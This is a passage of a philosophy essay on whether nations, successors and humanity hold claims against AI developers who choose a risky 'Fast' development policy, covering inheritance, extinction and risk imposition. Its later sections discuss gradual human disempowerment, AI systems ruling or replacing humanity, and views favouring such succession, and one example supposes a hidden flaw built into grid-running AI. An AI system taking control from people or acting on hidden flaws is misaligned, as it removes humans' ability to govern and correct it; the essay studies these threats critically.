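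Thompson's better answer is that people have moral reasons to maintain the practice, whether or not they want anything from posterity. Someone who has benefited from courts and schools that earlier citizens maintained is not excused from maintaining them by promising to ask nothing of the future. The argument then depends more on fairness than on consistency, but it is harder to evade.

### Being entitled as a successor

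In another of Thompson's examples, earlier generations spent a lot of money and effort preserving their city's historic buildings for posterity. The present generation has little interest in them, and the council, with overwhelming public support, replaces them with housing and shopping malls. Thompson held that this harms the next generation even if nobody misses the buildings, because that generation loses the chance to value and maintain the heritage.

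The redevelopment would also change who is born. A woman might exist only because her parents met in the new shopping mall. She can't say that the demolition made her worse off, but the buildings were meant for whoever lived in the city next, including her, and the council had no right to treat the buildings as its own. Similarly, if someone leaves a house in trust for their grandchildren and the trustee sells it and squanders the money, a grandchild born later can complain even if their parents met because of the sale.

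The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak person-affecting view, on which we can wrong an actual person without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Thompson's theory explains how. The council already had a duty to pass the buildings on, so we can say what its successors should have received without comparing anyone's life under two policies. The appeal to types of right-holder could explain how a future person might have a right, but not what they would have a right to.

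Critics can object, as they did about Kavka's slave child, that nobody could have kept the buildings for this particular woman. That is true, but the community may still be able to give her some of what she should have inherited. A government can reopen a university or restore an independent court without undoing anyone's birth. The same reasoning can support claims when a catastrophe comes eighty years after developers choose Fast. Successors can be entitled to an inheritance they did not receive, even though there may be no unpaid compensation from an earlier loss for them to inherit.

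### Whether the duty is really to the living

Some philosophers doubt that we can owe duties to our successors. Hubin thought that talk of obligations to future generations is shorthand for duties that concern them, much as scholars have a duty to interpret dead authors fairly without owing it to them. Another reason for doubt is the will theory of rights, which requires a right-holder to be able to exercise the right, for instance by demanding or waiving its enforcement, which neither the dead nor the unborn can do.

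Könczöl prefers to base the duty on the interests of people now alive. Many of them identify with a community and care about its future, so a policy that endangers its later members harms them too. He tests Thompson's view by reversing the story of Aunt Mabel. Suppose she is the atheist who wants to donate her organs, and her devout relative buries her intact to keep her life story from ending badly. The relative is still acting out of concern for Mabel, which suggests to Könczöl that people act from their own interest in the dead. He also thinks Thompson's duties are too weak, since they have no more force than any reasonable request from a contemporary. He argues that if we want something to outweigh present interests, other present interests are better suited to do so.

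This advice is useful to anyone trying to stop Fast, because a citizen who wants their country to survive can object today without first proving that unborn people have rights. But Könczöl concedes that rights of this kind cannot capture a conflict between generations. In the example of the historic buildings, if everyone now alive wants the mall, nobody has an interest that Könczöl could use against it, whereas Thompson thinks that the next generation still loses something it should have received.

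I think Thompson is right about this, because people who hold something for others cannot release themselves from the duty by agreeing among themselves. Könczöl's point about weight is harder to answer. Thompson claimed only that predecessors' demands have some moral weight, and a small weight might not justify delaying a cure for cancer by ten years.

### Ties that weaken with time

We usually care more about our children than about our distant descendants. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, considers whether this partiality could justify giving less weight to later generations, and calls the idea "discounting for kinship". If concern fell by 20% with each generation of 25 years, people a century from now would count for about 41% as much as people today (0.8⁴), and people five hundred years from now for about 1%. On these figures, a catastrophe would carry little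 weight if AI developers postponed it for long enough.

If successors are entitled to an inheritance, weaker affection for them does not reduce it. An executor cannot pay a distant cousin only part of a legacy just because the relationship is remote. Partiality may explain differences in what we give voluntarily, such as why we give our own children more presents than we give our neighbours' children.

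De-Shalit, by contrast, thinks that membership itself eventually ends. Könczöl replies that a change in values does not necessarily end a community. English people today disagree with their seventeenth-century predecessors about a great deal, but most would still say they belong to the same nation. The criteria for a community's persistence also allow for large changes in its culture. De-Shalit may be right about the year 3993, but 2150 is well within the life of many nations.

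Even if each generation had duties only to the next, those duties would cover some delayed dangers, because part of what each generation owes the next is the ability to provide for the one after. Suppose that developers build a hidden flaw into the AI systems that run a country's power grid, and it does no damage for three generations. The first generation would still have failed in its duty to the second, by leaving it a grid that seems sound but will break down when later generations need it.

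### Unjust communities

Some communities ask their successors to continue terrible things. Dees's ancestor Thomas Jones was a wheelwright in a Confederate cavalry unit from Texas. Dees feels some respect for him, and shame, but sees no reason to continue any tradition Jones might have passed down. Thompson likewise limits successors' duties to morally legitimate demands. If a government builds an AI system to spy on a minority, later officials have no duty to maintain it, and their successors have no right to inherit it.

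Although morality determines which traditions to keep, Dees argues that membership still matters because there are many good ways to run a society, and a tradition gives its members a reason to continue with one of them. It falls to the Danes to maintain the Danish parliament, even if some other assembly would work as well.

A community may also have treated its own successors badly. Thompson (2020), in *The Ethics of Intergenerational Relationships*, recalls Brian Barry's question of how people should respond if their predecessors left them a degraded world and did not care about their welfare. If duties to the future were only a return for gifts from the past, those people might owe their successors nothing. Thompson agrees that some inheritances are not gifts, since greedy people leave their wealth behind only because they cannot take it with them. But the survivors of an AI catastrophe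 would still have hopes that depend on later people, and so would have reason to leave their children something better than they received.

### People in other countries

A theory of national inheritance seems to leave out everyone outside the nation. Suppose a rich country's developers choose Fast, and its citizens get most of the early medicines and income. In 2100, one of its AI systems wrecks the power and water supply of a poorer country, which had no say in the choice. The rich country is barely affected, so its successors inherit everything they should. The people of the poorer country are not among those successors. On de-Shalit's view, they could appeal only to the general duty against enormous harm. Dees deliberately limits his partnership to national societies, though he allows that we may have duties to foreigners for other reasons.

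Wilhelm summarises Thompson's answer as two principles. A country must respect the entitlement of people elsewhere to maintain their own relationships between generations. If it fails, it must try to put things right so that those relationships can recover. In the example, the poorer country's citizens were maintaining its waterworks and schools for their own successors. The foreign developers had no duty to maintain them, but they had a duty not to wreck them. An arsonist who burns down a town's library wrongs the townspeople whether or not he lives there. A successor in the poorer country can therefore have a claim against the rich country because she is a member of her own.

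This deals with the example well, but it still favours people whose communities have a lot to pass on. A catastrophe that destroyed an old university town would interrupt a larger inheritance than one that struck a refugee camp, where people might have little to leave. Thompson expected her principles to require redistribution from rich countries to poor ones, which would help. Vernon prefers rights that people have whoever they are, and compares future generations to strangers whose basic interests we must protect. That would cover the refugees, but the non-identity problem would return. Another possibility is to treat the whole world as one community.

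### What a successor could claim

Suppose we could score the country each generation inherits. The developers' generation inherited a country scoring 100 and could have left one scoring at least 100. After the catastrophe under Fast, Rita's generation inherits one scoring 70, whereas its counterpart under Slow would have inherited one scoring 150.

Rita can't claim the missing 80 as compensation for being worse off, because she would not have existed under Slow. As a successor, she can say that people in her position should have received at least 100, which leaves a shortfall of 30. Dees's view that each generation should leave things somewhat better if it can would increase the shortfall a little. But neither Thompson's theory nor Weiss's standard entitles Rita to all the growth that Slow would have brought.

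Rita's claim is to a fair inheritance rather than to compensation for a personal loss, though a government might owe her something in place of institutions it could no longer restore. The inheritance would consist mainly of institutions such as self-government, courts and schools. Her brother, who says the country means nothing to him, could make the same claim, because it depends on membership, not attachment. Neither could demand equality with earlier generations on the usual grounds that large inequalities prevent citizens from relating to one another as equals. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that such reasons do not apply between generations that never overlap.

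The strength of the claim would also depend on what the developers' generation gained by taking the risk. Thompson discusses an example from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which one generation makes sacrifices to found excellent universities and the next lets them decline. Baier thought that the second generation wronged both the founders and the people who came later. Thompson adds that the second generation may have done nothing wrong if it spent the money on better schools instead, but that Baier's verdict is much more plausible if it spent the money on passing entertainments. The early gains from Fast could be like either kind of spending. New vaccines would benefit later people too, whereas a decade of extra consumption would mostly benefit those who enjoyed it.

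If there is no catastrophe, people in 2150 receive their full inheritance under either policy, so they have no shortfall to claim for. If a catastrophe happens under Slow, they may inherit as little as Rita did, but their predecessors could reply that they had taken reasonable care. If the country ends, it will have no later members to claim anything, though Thompson could still say that the developers betrayed the people who had maintained it for posterity.

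Rita would also have difficulty getting anyone to pay. The developers' generation will be dead when she grows up, and only her own country will still have the duty. But the catastrophe impoverished that country, and any money it gave her would come from her and her fellow citizens. Her claim would be worth much more if the AI company still existed, or if the developers had come from a rich foreign country.

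## Humanity as the community put at risk

A national inheritance is worth little to refugees whose country had almost nothing to leave them, but they belong to humanity as fully as anyone else does. Humanity also existed before anyone could choose between the Fast and Slow policies, so a claim that belonged to it would avoid the non-identity problem. However, "humanity" is a vague word, and it may not name anything that could hold a claim.

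### What the word can mean

"Humanity" can mean everyone now alive, or the human species through time, including the dead and future people. It can also mean a moral quality, as when a prison guard shows some humanity. German uses *Menschheit* for humankind and *Menschlichkeit* for the quality. Some people also hope that humanity will become a political community, with institutions that act for all of it.

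"Humanity" can mean a moral quality, everyone now alive, or humankind through time. A moral quality cannot hold a claim, although an act may violate it. Everyone now alive belongs to the present generation, and few of them will still be alive in 2150. A claim about delayed catastrophes would therefore have to belong to humankind through time.

Philosophers who write about extinction often seem to think of humanity as something that lasts while its members come and go, though they don't say so, as Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, warns that extinction would destroy "our potential". Finneron-Burns remarks that she is forty, can expect about forty-three more years and will probably make no scientific discoveries, yet Ord's "our" includes her. He must therefore mean humanity in this lasting sense.

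She tests several definitions against imagined disasters. In one, only a man and a woman survive, with no prospect of rebuilding the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. The table compares three definitions of humanity.

| What happens | The human species | Human abilities and flourishing, in any being | Human beings with those abilities, who flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
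| Two people survive and cannot rebuild | Continues for now | Almost gone | Has ended |
| A virus destroys everyone's reason | Continues | Have ended | Has ended |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | Continues | Flourishing has ended | Has ended |
| Thriving uploaded minds or conscious AI replace people | Has ended | Continue | Has ended |

Finneron-Burns prefers the definition in the last column because it fits what many people value about humanity, but it works less well for identifying a claimant. If an AI-run dictatorship made everyone wretched for a century, then collapsed, and people recovered, her definition would imply that humanity had ended and later begun again. It is more natural to think that humanity continued to exist and suffered for a century, just as an enslaved people is still a people and has serious grounds for complaint.

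The tests for whether a nation survives are more useful here. Johann Frick imagines human generations that live one after another, each unaware that the previous one existed. The species would survive, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. This suggests that humanity continues through teaching and memory as well as descent.

### Whether "everyone" is too loose a group

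Herstein compared a generation to the group of people who eat tomatoes, and his objection could also be raised against treating humanity as a holder of claims. Humans have more in common than tomato eaters do, because they have inherited crops, languages and mathematics over thousands of years. But lasting a long time does not give something interests. The dodo also lasted a long time, and it would be odd to say that sailors wronged the species as well as the birds they killed.

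Shared danger might unite people more closely. Twenty strangers in a lifeboat have far more reason to care about one another than passengers on a delayed train. But the fact that each of them wants to survive does not create a group with its own desire to survive. They become a group when they start to ration the water and take turns rowing. AI risk may likewise give people a reason to organise, but being at risk does not by itself make them a group.

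People also face the danger on unequal terms. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, objects that transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human limits, claim to care about all of humanity but rely on a universal notion of it that has quite different implications in practice. The same worry could apply to fast AI development, which might give a rich country new medicines twenty years before a poor one while exposing both to the risk of extinction from the start.

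Common projects give people something to succeed or fail at together. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which the organisation declared eradicated in 1980, depended on both Cold War superpowers and on vaccinators in dozens of poor countries. No country could have eradicated the disease alone. But eradication is good because people no longer catch smallpox, and each person has their own interest in not catching it.

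A better reply appeals to institutions. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), anything in control must be able to set and revise goals, observe its surroundings, and respond to them strongly enough to make a difference. Its parts must also have aims that fit with its own. One of the paper's examples is the Apollo programme, through which the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon and used up to 400,000 workers to achieve it. Humanity has no government that could set goals for it this way, but national governments sometimes set them jointly.

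In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they tightened the limits several times as evidence of the damage grew. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Humanity has exercised far less control over carbon emissions, and hardly any over the pace of AI development.

Ord goes further and asks readers to picture humanity as a single agent. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and he puts our age at about 200,000. If we scale a million years down to a human life of eighty, humanity is sixteen, old enough to get into serious trouble but not yet good at thinking ahead. The comparison helps to show how a policy can be reckless for humanity even when it suits everyone who chooses it. It does not show that humanity is an agent, because humanity was never asked about Fast and so did not choose it in the way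 a sixteen-year-old chooses to drive too fast.

Humanity is much less organised than the Cherokee Nation. It is more organised than the set of people who eat tomatoes, because its members can sometimes make decisions together that cover almost everyone. If humanity has any interest of its own, the best candidate is an interest in keeping that ability.

### Extinction as a loss to humanity

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. In a world of eight billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second would kill another 80 million, so his judgement is hard to explain if only the victims count.

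A claim that belongs to humanity could explain it without counting people who never exist. Suppose that Fast leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone in 2110, and that people would have survived for many thousands of years under Slow. The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity already exists when the developers choose Fast.
2. Things can go better or worse for humanity itself, in a way that matters morally.
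3. Extinction in 2110 takes from humanity a future that would have been good for it.
4. Taking such a future away without justification wrongs whoever loses it.

The argument treats humanity's extinction like a person's death. A woman's death at twenty can be bad for her because it deprives her of the decades she would otherwise have had, and nobody has to exist afterwards to suffer the loss. On this view, extinction would likewise deprive humanity of its future. That future would have included the lives of people born in the year 3000, though those people lose nothing by never existing.

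Some philosophers think people who never exist could have claims. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) draws on Parfit's later view that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it is not *better* for them than never existing. It concludes that contractualists need not rule out such "existential" claims, which might be weaker than the claims of people who already exist. If this is right, there is less need to treat humanity itself as a claimant. But it is hard to say who holds these claims. A couple could have conceived a different child every month for years, and it seems wrong to say each of those possible children had a claim against them.

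The second premise is the most doubtful. The woman's future would have been good for her because she would have lived it, but humanity presumably has no experiences apart from those of people. An individualist can say that humanity's future would have been good only because of the lives in it. If the people who would have lived those lives have no complaint about never existing, it is not obvious why humanity should have a complaint about the absence of those lives.

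A defender can reply that humanity already has the ability to decide its own future and would lose it, as the country that became uninhabitable in 2090 did. But humanity governs itself much less than a country does, so its claim on this ground is weaker.

On this reply, it matters who decides. If everyone agreed, after decades of free discussion, to have no more children, and the last people died contented, humanity would have ended by its own decision. If a few developers caused extinction instead, they would take that decision away from everyone else.

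Even someone who welcomes extinction could accept this distinction. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) describes antinatalism as the view that extinction is better than survival, even if future people would be happy and make nobody else worse off. An antinatalist would reject the third premise, because they do not think the lost future would have been good, but they could still deny that a company was entitled to decide for everyone whether humanity survives.

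### Accounts that find the wrong elsewhere

Other philosophers think we can explain why causing extinction is wrong without treating humanity as a victim. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four possible reasons: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause people psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, because an objection has to come from someone the act affects.

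Her view gives the people alive when the developers choose Fast a powerful objection if that choice kills them. It gives a weaker objection to victims born after the choice, because of the non-identity problem. It also implies that a painless loss of fertility might wrong nobody if people did not mind it. Her account includes no duties to humanity as such.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) helps to explain why people would usually mind if humanity died out. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Many would lose interest in what they are doing. A cancer researcher's work, for example, may mainly help people she never meets, and it would seem much less worthwhile if those people were never going to live. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value now depends on others living after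 us.

Developers who endanger humanity's survival therefore endanger something that gives purpose to the lives of many people now living. The researcher existed before the choice, so the non-identity problem does not apply to her complaint. But the claim is personal, and not everyone is in her position. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, an essay about the idea that AI should replace us, feels no more attachment to humans ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AI. On Scheffler's account, developers might owe that commenter much less.

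Frick thinks that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because of what it does for anyone. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* distinguishes the wish to conserve something valuable from the aim of adding more flourishing lives. Someone with only the second aim would think it just as good for trillions of happy people to live at once and then die out as for the same lives to be spread over a million years. Frick can prefer the longer history without wanting the largest possible population.

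Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is unlike the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without making more sphinxes. Humanity is more like a forest, because we can preserve it only by replacing members that die. Frick could accept this, since foresters replace trees without trying to plant as many as possible. But his view does not give humanity a claim, because humanity, like the Sphinx, may be valuable without being owed anything. We have reasons to protect the Sphinx, but someone who smashed it would wrong Egyptians and perhaps everyone who wanted to see it, not the Sphinx itself.

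Unfinished projects give humanity a different reason to continue. Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a great shame if the human adventure stopped with important business undone. Parfit described people who care more about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world than about the sum of happiness, and who expect the highest achievements to lie in the future. Such views explain why it would be worse for humanity to end partway through a project than after finishing it. But if only completion matters, someone else could finish some projects for us; an AI system could presumably complete a star catalogue, though not our attempt to govern ourselves justly, because that requires us to be there.

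Past generations may also have claims. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2020) argues that causing extinction would wrong our forebears, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Many of them gave up their comfort or their lives for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. No AI policy can affect whether those people existed, so the non-identity problem does not apply to their claims.

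It is less clear how much the dead can demand. If everyone freely chose not to have children, honouring the sacrifices of the dead would require some people to become parents against their will, which seems too much to ask. The argument is more persuasive against developers who could wait for better safeguards. It comes closer than Scheffler's or Frick's view to showing that something is owed to humanity, because the dead are part of humanity through time, but strictly the debt is to those who made the sacrifices.

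### Crimes against humanity and common heritage

International law already treats some acts as crimes against humanity. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, they include murder, enslavement and other acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The name suggests that humanity is a victim as well as the people directly harmed.

David Luban, in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004), takes "humanity" to mean both humankind and the quality of being human. People have to live in organised political groups, and those groups can turn on them. A government that massacres its own subjects exploits a vulnerability we all share, so we all have an interest in suppressing such crimes. Luban's argument rests on an interest that each human being has, so it does not require humankind to be an organised community.

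In *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005), Larry May argues that a crime must involve harm connected with groups to harm humanity enough to justify international prosecution. Either the attackers choose victims because of the victims' group membership, or a state or similar body takes part. An army that murders people because of their religion harms humanity in this sense, while someone who murders a neighbour over a debt does not.

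Neither theory fits Fast very well. Developers who hope to cure diseases are not attacking civilians, however dangerous their methods. If their system killed everyone, it would not have selected victims by religion or nationality, so the case would fail May's first condition. It might meet his second if a government had directed the project. It would be strange if killing everyone counted as a harm to humanity only when a state was involved, but the theories were designed to address persecution, not accidents on this scale.

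In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), Catriona McKinnon proposes a new international crime to fill the gap. She calls it *postericide* and defines it as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. It could apply to AI developers who knew the danger and went ahead without a good enough reason. But legislators could make such conduct a crime without deciding whether humanity has claims, just as cruelty to animals was a crime long before most people believed in animal rights.

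The law of the sea gives humanity a more definite status. In 1967, Malta's ambassador Arvid Pardo urged the United Nations to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea vests rights to the seabed's minerals in "mankind as a whole" and sets up an authority to act on its behalf. Humanity can therefore hold a legal right without having a mind or a parliament.

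A similar treaty could give humanity a share of the AI windfall, but it would create that share rather than recognise an existing one. The right to share in minerals or profits is also very different from a claim not to be endangered. Moreover, legal status proves little about moral standing. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and people can support that law without thinking a river can be wronged. The seabed regime shows only that humanity can hold rights without being organised, if states agree on someone to exercise them.

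### Losing control without dying out

People's interest in deciding their own future can suffer even if everyone survives. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call one way this could happen *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that small improvements in AI could be enough to weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

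The argument starts from these systems' dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives ordinary people some influence even where elections are unfair. If AI systems do most of the work, a government could draw its revenue from a few AI companies and rely on machines to keep order. Strikes would lose their force, and voters might find it harder to make officials listen. The companies could also use their wealth to change the rules, making it easier for people to lose further influence.

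The effect can begin with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people's beliefs, values and actions can become less their own when they rely on AI. It does not treat all deference as disempowering. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, has not lost control of their life. But if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values and outcompete people working alone, an increasing amount of important work could depart from those values too.

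*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. People who had lost their jobs might vote for restrictions or sabotage data centres long before they became powerless. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it does not change who would lose if it happened.

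A temporary loss of influence is also different from a permanent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents people's effective influence at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1. People can score high on it without supervising every machine. The paper separately considers the probability, *Q*, that people keep or regain meaningful influence once a hazardous process has begun, so the chance of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. If people's influence were only 0.2 in 2080 but *Q* were 0.9, there would be a 10% chance that they never regained meaningful influence.

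Gradual disempowerment is the clearest example of a loss that belongs to a collective. No citizen of a large democracy can dismiss its government alone, so when elections stop mattering, the electorate loses that power rather than any individual citizen. Similarly, only people acting together could ever have decided how fast to develop AI, so they could lose that ability only as a group.

An individualist will ask whether it matters that humans lose power to AI systems if everyone lives well. European aristocrats lost much of their power as their countries industrialised, and many of their descendants were healthier and more comfortable than their ancestors. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could vote. If AI systems governed permanently, nobody could change course, including people who had never agreed to be governed by AI.

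Some people in the AI industry would accept handing control of humanity to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a major AI laboratory who expects a superintelligent AI to rule everyone. The employee does not prefer this outcome but thinks it much better than extinction. Teslo objects that even optimistic versions of this future leave little room for human self-determination. In late 2026, Dario Amodei rejected the suggestion that he or Anthropic supports such a handover, but Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

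Suppose everyone alive voted for a benevolent AI ruler. This would be far less objectionable than a company imposing one, but a permanent handover would still leave everyone born later with no chance to undo it. When a country votes to join its neighbour, by contrast, its people keep votes in the larger country and can campaign for independence. If Thompson is right that people cannot release themselves from duties to their successors by agreeing among themselves, the living would be entitled to try out an AI government but not to make it irreversible.

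### Whether successors would continue humanity

Something that people regard as humanity's successor might also replace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord says his definition should include any new kinds of moral agent that we bring about. On these definitions, humanity could continue even if AI systems replaced every human being. Finneron-Burns rejects this result. She appeals to Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter from our point of view even if it makes no difference to the universe, and holds that it matters to us that human beings are the ones who think, create and flourish.

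Others would welcome AI replacing humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, describes a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggested that AI might carry it further. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and that we should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if AI systems would live much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for them.

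Supporters of succession do not all want the same thing. *Alignment and Succession* separates the view that people should no longer steer the future from the view that a universe without human experience could be just as good or better. Someone could hold only the first view, and want AI systems to govern while people carry on with their lives. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, says that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with computers or uploading their minds. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to transform their whole bodies and minds. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, treats such a transformation as another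 way of ending our species.

Whether humanity remains the same community depends more on continuity than on biology. If parents gradually adopted genetic changes over five hundred years, their distant descendants might be unable to have children with anyone alive today. Each generation would still have grown up with the previous one, learned from it and decided what to change. This looks like the same community with different bodies. Uploading is harder to judge because the answer depends on whether a person survives the process. If the upload is only a copy, a policy that uploaded everyone and destroyed their bodies would kill everyone.

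Replacement by AI is different again. The systems would have learned from our books and conversations, but even such a close causal connection with humanity would not be enough to make them part of it, just as a conqueror who destroys a people does not continue that people by keeping its library.

A broad definition would also benefit anyone who caused our extinction. If the AI systems that replaced us counted as humanity, then humanity would have survived even if every human being were dead, and it could not complain that anyone had ended it. Bostrom and Ord chose their definitions to describe which futures are worth wanting. The definitions may be useful for that, but they are a poor guide to who has a claim against the developers of the systems that take over.

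Supporters of letting AI succeed humanity can fairly object that humanity's claim to keep its place favours our own species for no good reason. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" when Musk opposed letting digital minds take over. But a claim to keep what one has does not depend on being better than others. A family can object to the neighbours moving into its house without showing that it makes better use of the house than they would. The same principle would protect conscious AI systems once they existed, and might entitle them to a share in deciding what happens next.

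People could then admit AI systems as fellow members of the community, much as an orchestra takes on new players. It could still be the same orchestra after many years, even if none of the original players were left. But if the newcomers had locked the other players out of the hall, those players would have a complaint no matter how well the newcomers played.

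## Whether risk alone wrongs a community, and what it would be owed

If a hundred countries choose Fast, about ninety-five will avoid a catastrophe, and their people will inherit everything they should. Under the fourth premise of the group-based argument, endangering a community without justification wrongs it, so developers may have wronged those countries anyway. To test that premise, we need to know why it is wrong to put anyone at risk when no harm follows.

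### Near misses

Suppose a woman enters her sleeping housemate's room, plays Russian roulette on her and leaves when the gun fails to fire. She never does it again, and the housemate never finds out. Almost everyone thinks she did something seriously wrong. Bowen (2022) uses a similar case in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* to test the idea that risk matters because it is itself a harm.

On Bowen's reading of Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), risk can harm people because they want to avoid it, and not getting what we want may be bad for us. Bowen objects that we usually want to avoid risk only in order to avoid injury. If a man wants snow only so that he can ski, but stays at home, the snow does him no good. The housemate likewise wanted to avoid the risk only so that she wouldn't be shot, and nobody shot her. Some people may dislike risk for its own sake, but playing roulette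 with someone who doesn't would be no more acceptable.

John Oberdiek holds instead that risk takes away safe options, and that we need a range of worthwhile options to lead our own lives. If someone hides traps in a field, you lose the option of walking there safely, even if you never try to. Bowen replies that playing Russian roulette with a baby would plainly be wrong, even though a baby cannot yet choose how to live. It is also hard to name an option that the sleeping housemate lost.

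Kumar (2018) argues in *Risking Future Generations* that imposing a risk on people can wrong them whether or not the risk is itself a harm. A driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle wrongs them both, even if he hits nobody, because they were entitled to more careful driving. Kumar relies on Scanlon's test of which rules nobody could reasonably reject. We have to assess a rule before we know whom it will hurt, so we compare the reasons that people in each position typically have, and give less weight to less likely injuries. People on the street have strong reasons to reject a rule that permits reckless driving, while drivers have only weak reasons to want one.

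This explanation is the most convincing because it covers babies and sleepers without counting a lucky escape as an injury. Kumar also uses it against the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple are advised to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because without it their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice, and the child turns out to be healthy. They still put their child at risk, even if the child never carried the dangerous mutation, because risk depends on what they could know when they decided. Parfit's risky energy policy likewise puts later people at risk, whoever they turn out to be.

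Parfit said that he would waive any right that his mother violated by causing him to exist. Kumar replies that later people may be glad to exist and still blame those who chose the risky policy, since they should judge it by its expected effects on future people in general. If that is right, Rita can complain about Fast herself, without needing her country to do so for her. But Kumar accepts that if nobody ends up living in the further future, the policy was wrong even though it wronged no future person. A community that already exists when the developers choose could still be a victim in that case, so the collective claim would cover a case that future individuals' claims do not.

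### What a community loses by being at risk

A nation cannot feel fear or suffer bodily injury. Its citizens may be afraid, but their fear harms them rather than the nation.

An organised state can aim to avoid risk. New Zealand has banned nuclear weapons from its territory since 1987. But a state presumably wants to avoid nuclear risk because it wants to avoid nuclear disaster, so Bowen's objection to Finkelstein applies here too. Known risks can also cost money. If a country spends $10 billion on a backup power grid because foreign AI systems might disable the main one, it has lost $10 billion whether or not they ever do. This loss is real, but a country that never noticed the danger would not suffer it.

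Oberdiek's account suits a self-governing country better than a sleeping housemate. Once anyone can copy a dangerous AI system, a small state may no longer be able to connect its hospitals to the internet safely, and it would have lost that option even if nobody attacked it. A catastrophe that might strike whatever the country did would not remove any particular option, but Seth Lazar, whose work Bowen also discusses, gives a broader explanation, which is that the more we depend on luck, the less control we have over our lives. A country whose survival depends on a foreign company's luck has less control over its future, which matters if communities have an interest in governing themselves.

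But the difficulty about babies also arises for some communities. The Cherokee Nation has a government with options to lose, whereas a diaspora may have no shared decision-making body. It would be strange if developers could endanger a people more freely because it was badly organised.

Kumar's approach avoids this difficulty if, as Page proposed, we can owe a group a justification. We can then ask what reasons communities typically have to reject a rule that lets others risk a community's institutions or survival. Those reasons do not depend on who the members turn out to be. An individualist will deny that a community's reasons count separately from its members' reasons, but this objection belongs to the existing disagreement about whether groups matter in themselves and is no stronger when no catastrophe occurs.

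### When a country accepts the risk itself

A patient who freely agrees to an operation with a 4% risk of death cannot normally complain that the surgeon put her at risk. Suppose a country's parliament votes for Fast, after a long public debate, to get the medicines sooner. If the country holds a claim as a single body and has accepted the risk through its proper procedure, the developers do not seem to wrong it. The country does not seem to wrong itself either, any more than a climber wrongs herself by going up a mountain. Even if the climber had a duty to herself to stay at home, she could presumably release herself from it.

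But the climber risks her own life, whereas many of the people who may suffer under Fast have not been born when the country votes. Parfit's risky energy policy was also a community's choice about its own future, and Kumar thinks that such a choice wrongs later people. Thompson's view that people cannot release themselves from duties to their successors supports the same conclusion. The vote could therefore remove the country's claim as a single body without removing its later members' claim to a decent inheritance.

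The living can accept some risks on behalf of a people that spans generations, even though they are only one part of it. Only the living can operate a country's procedures, and a country that could never accept risks for its later members could not build a dam or defend itself.

Parents may agree to risky surgery that will probably benefit a child who is too young to decide, but not in exchange for a free holiday for themselves. Present citizens could likewise accept a risk on behalf of later citizens if those later citizens can expect to gain. Suppose Fast adds four percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, but its vaccines cut the chance of an equally bad pandemic from 10% to 3%. A careful guardian might well accept that, but should refuse if Fast offered only a decade of higher spending.

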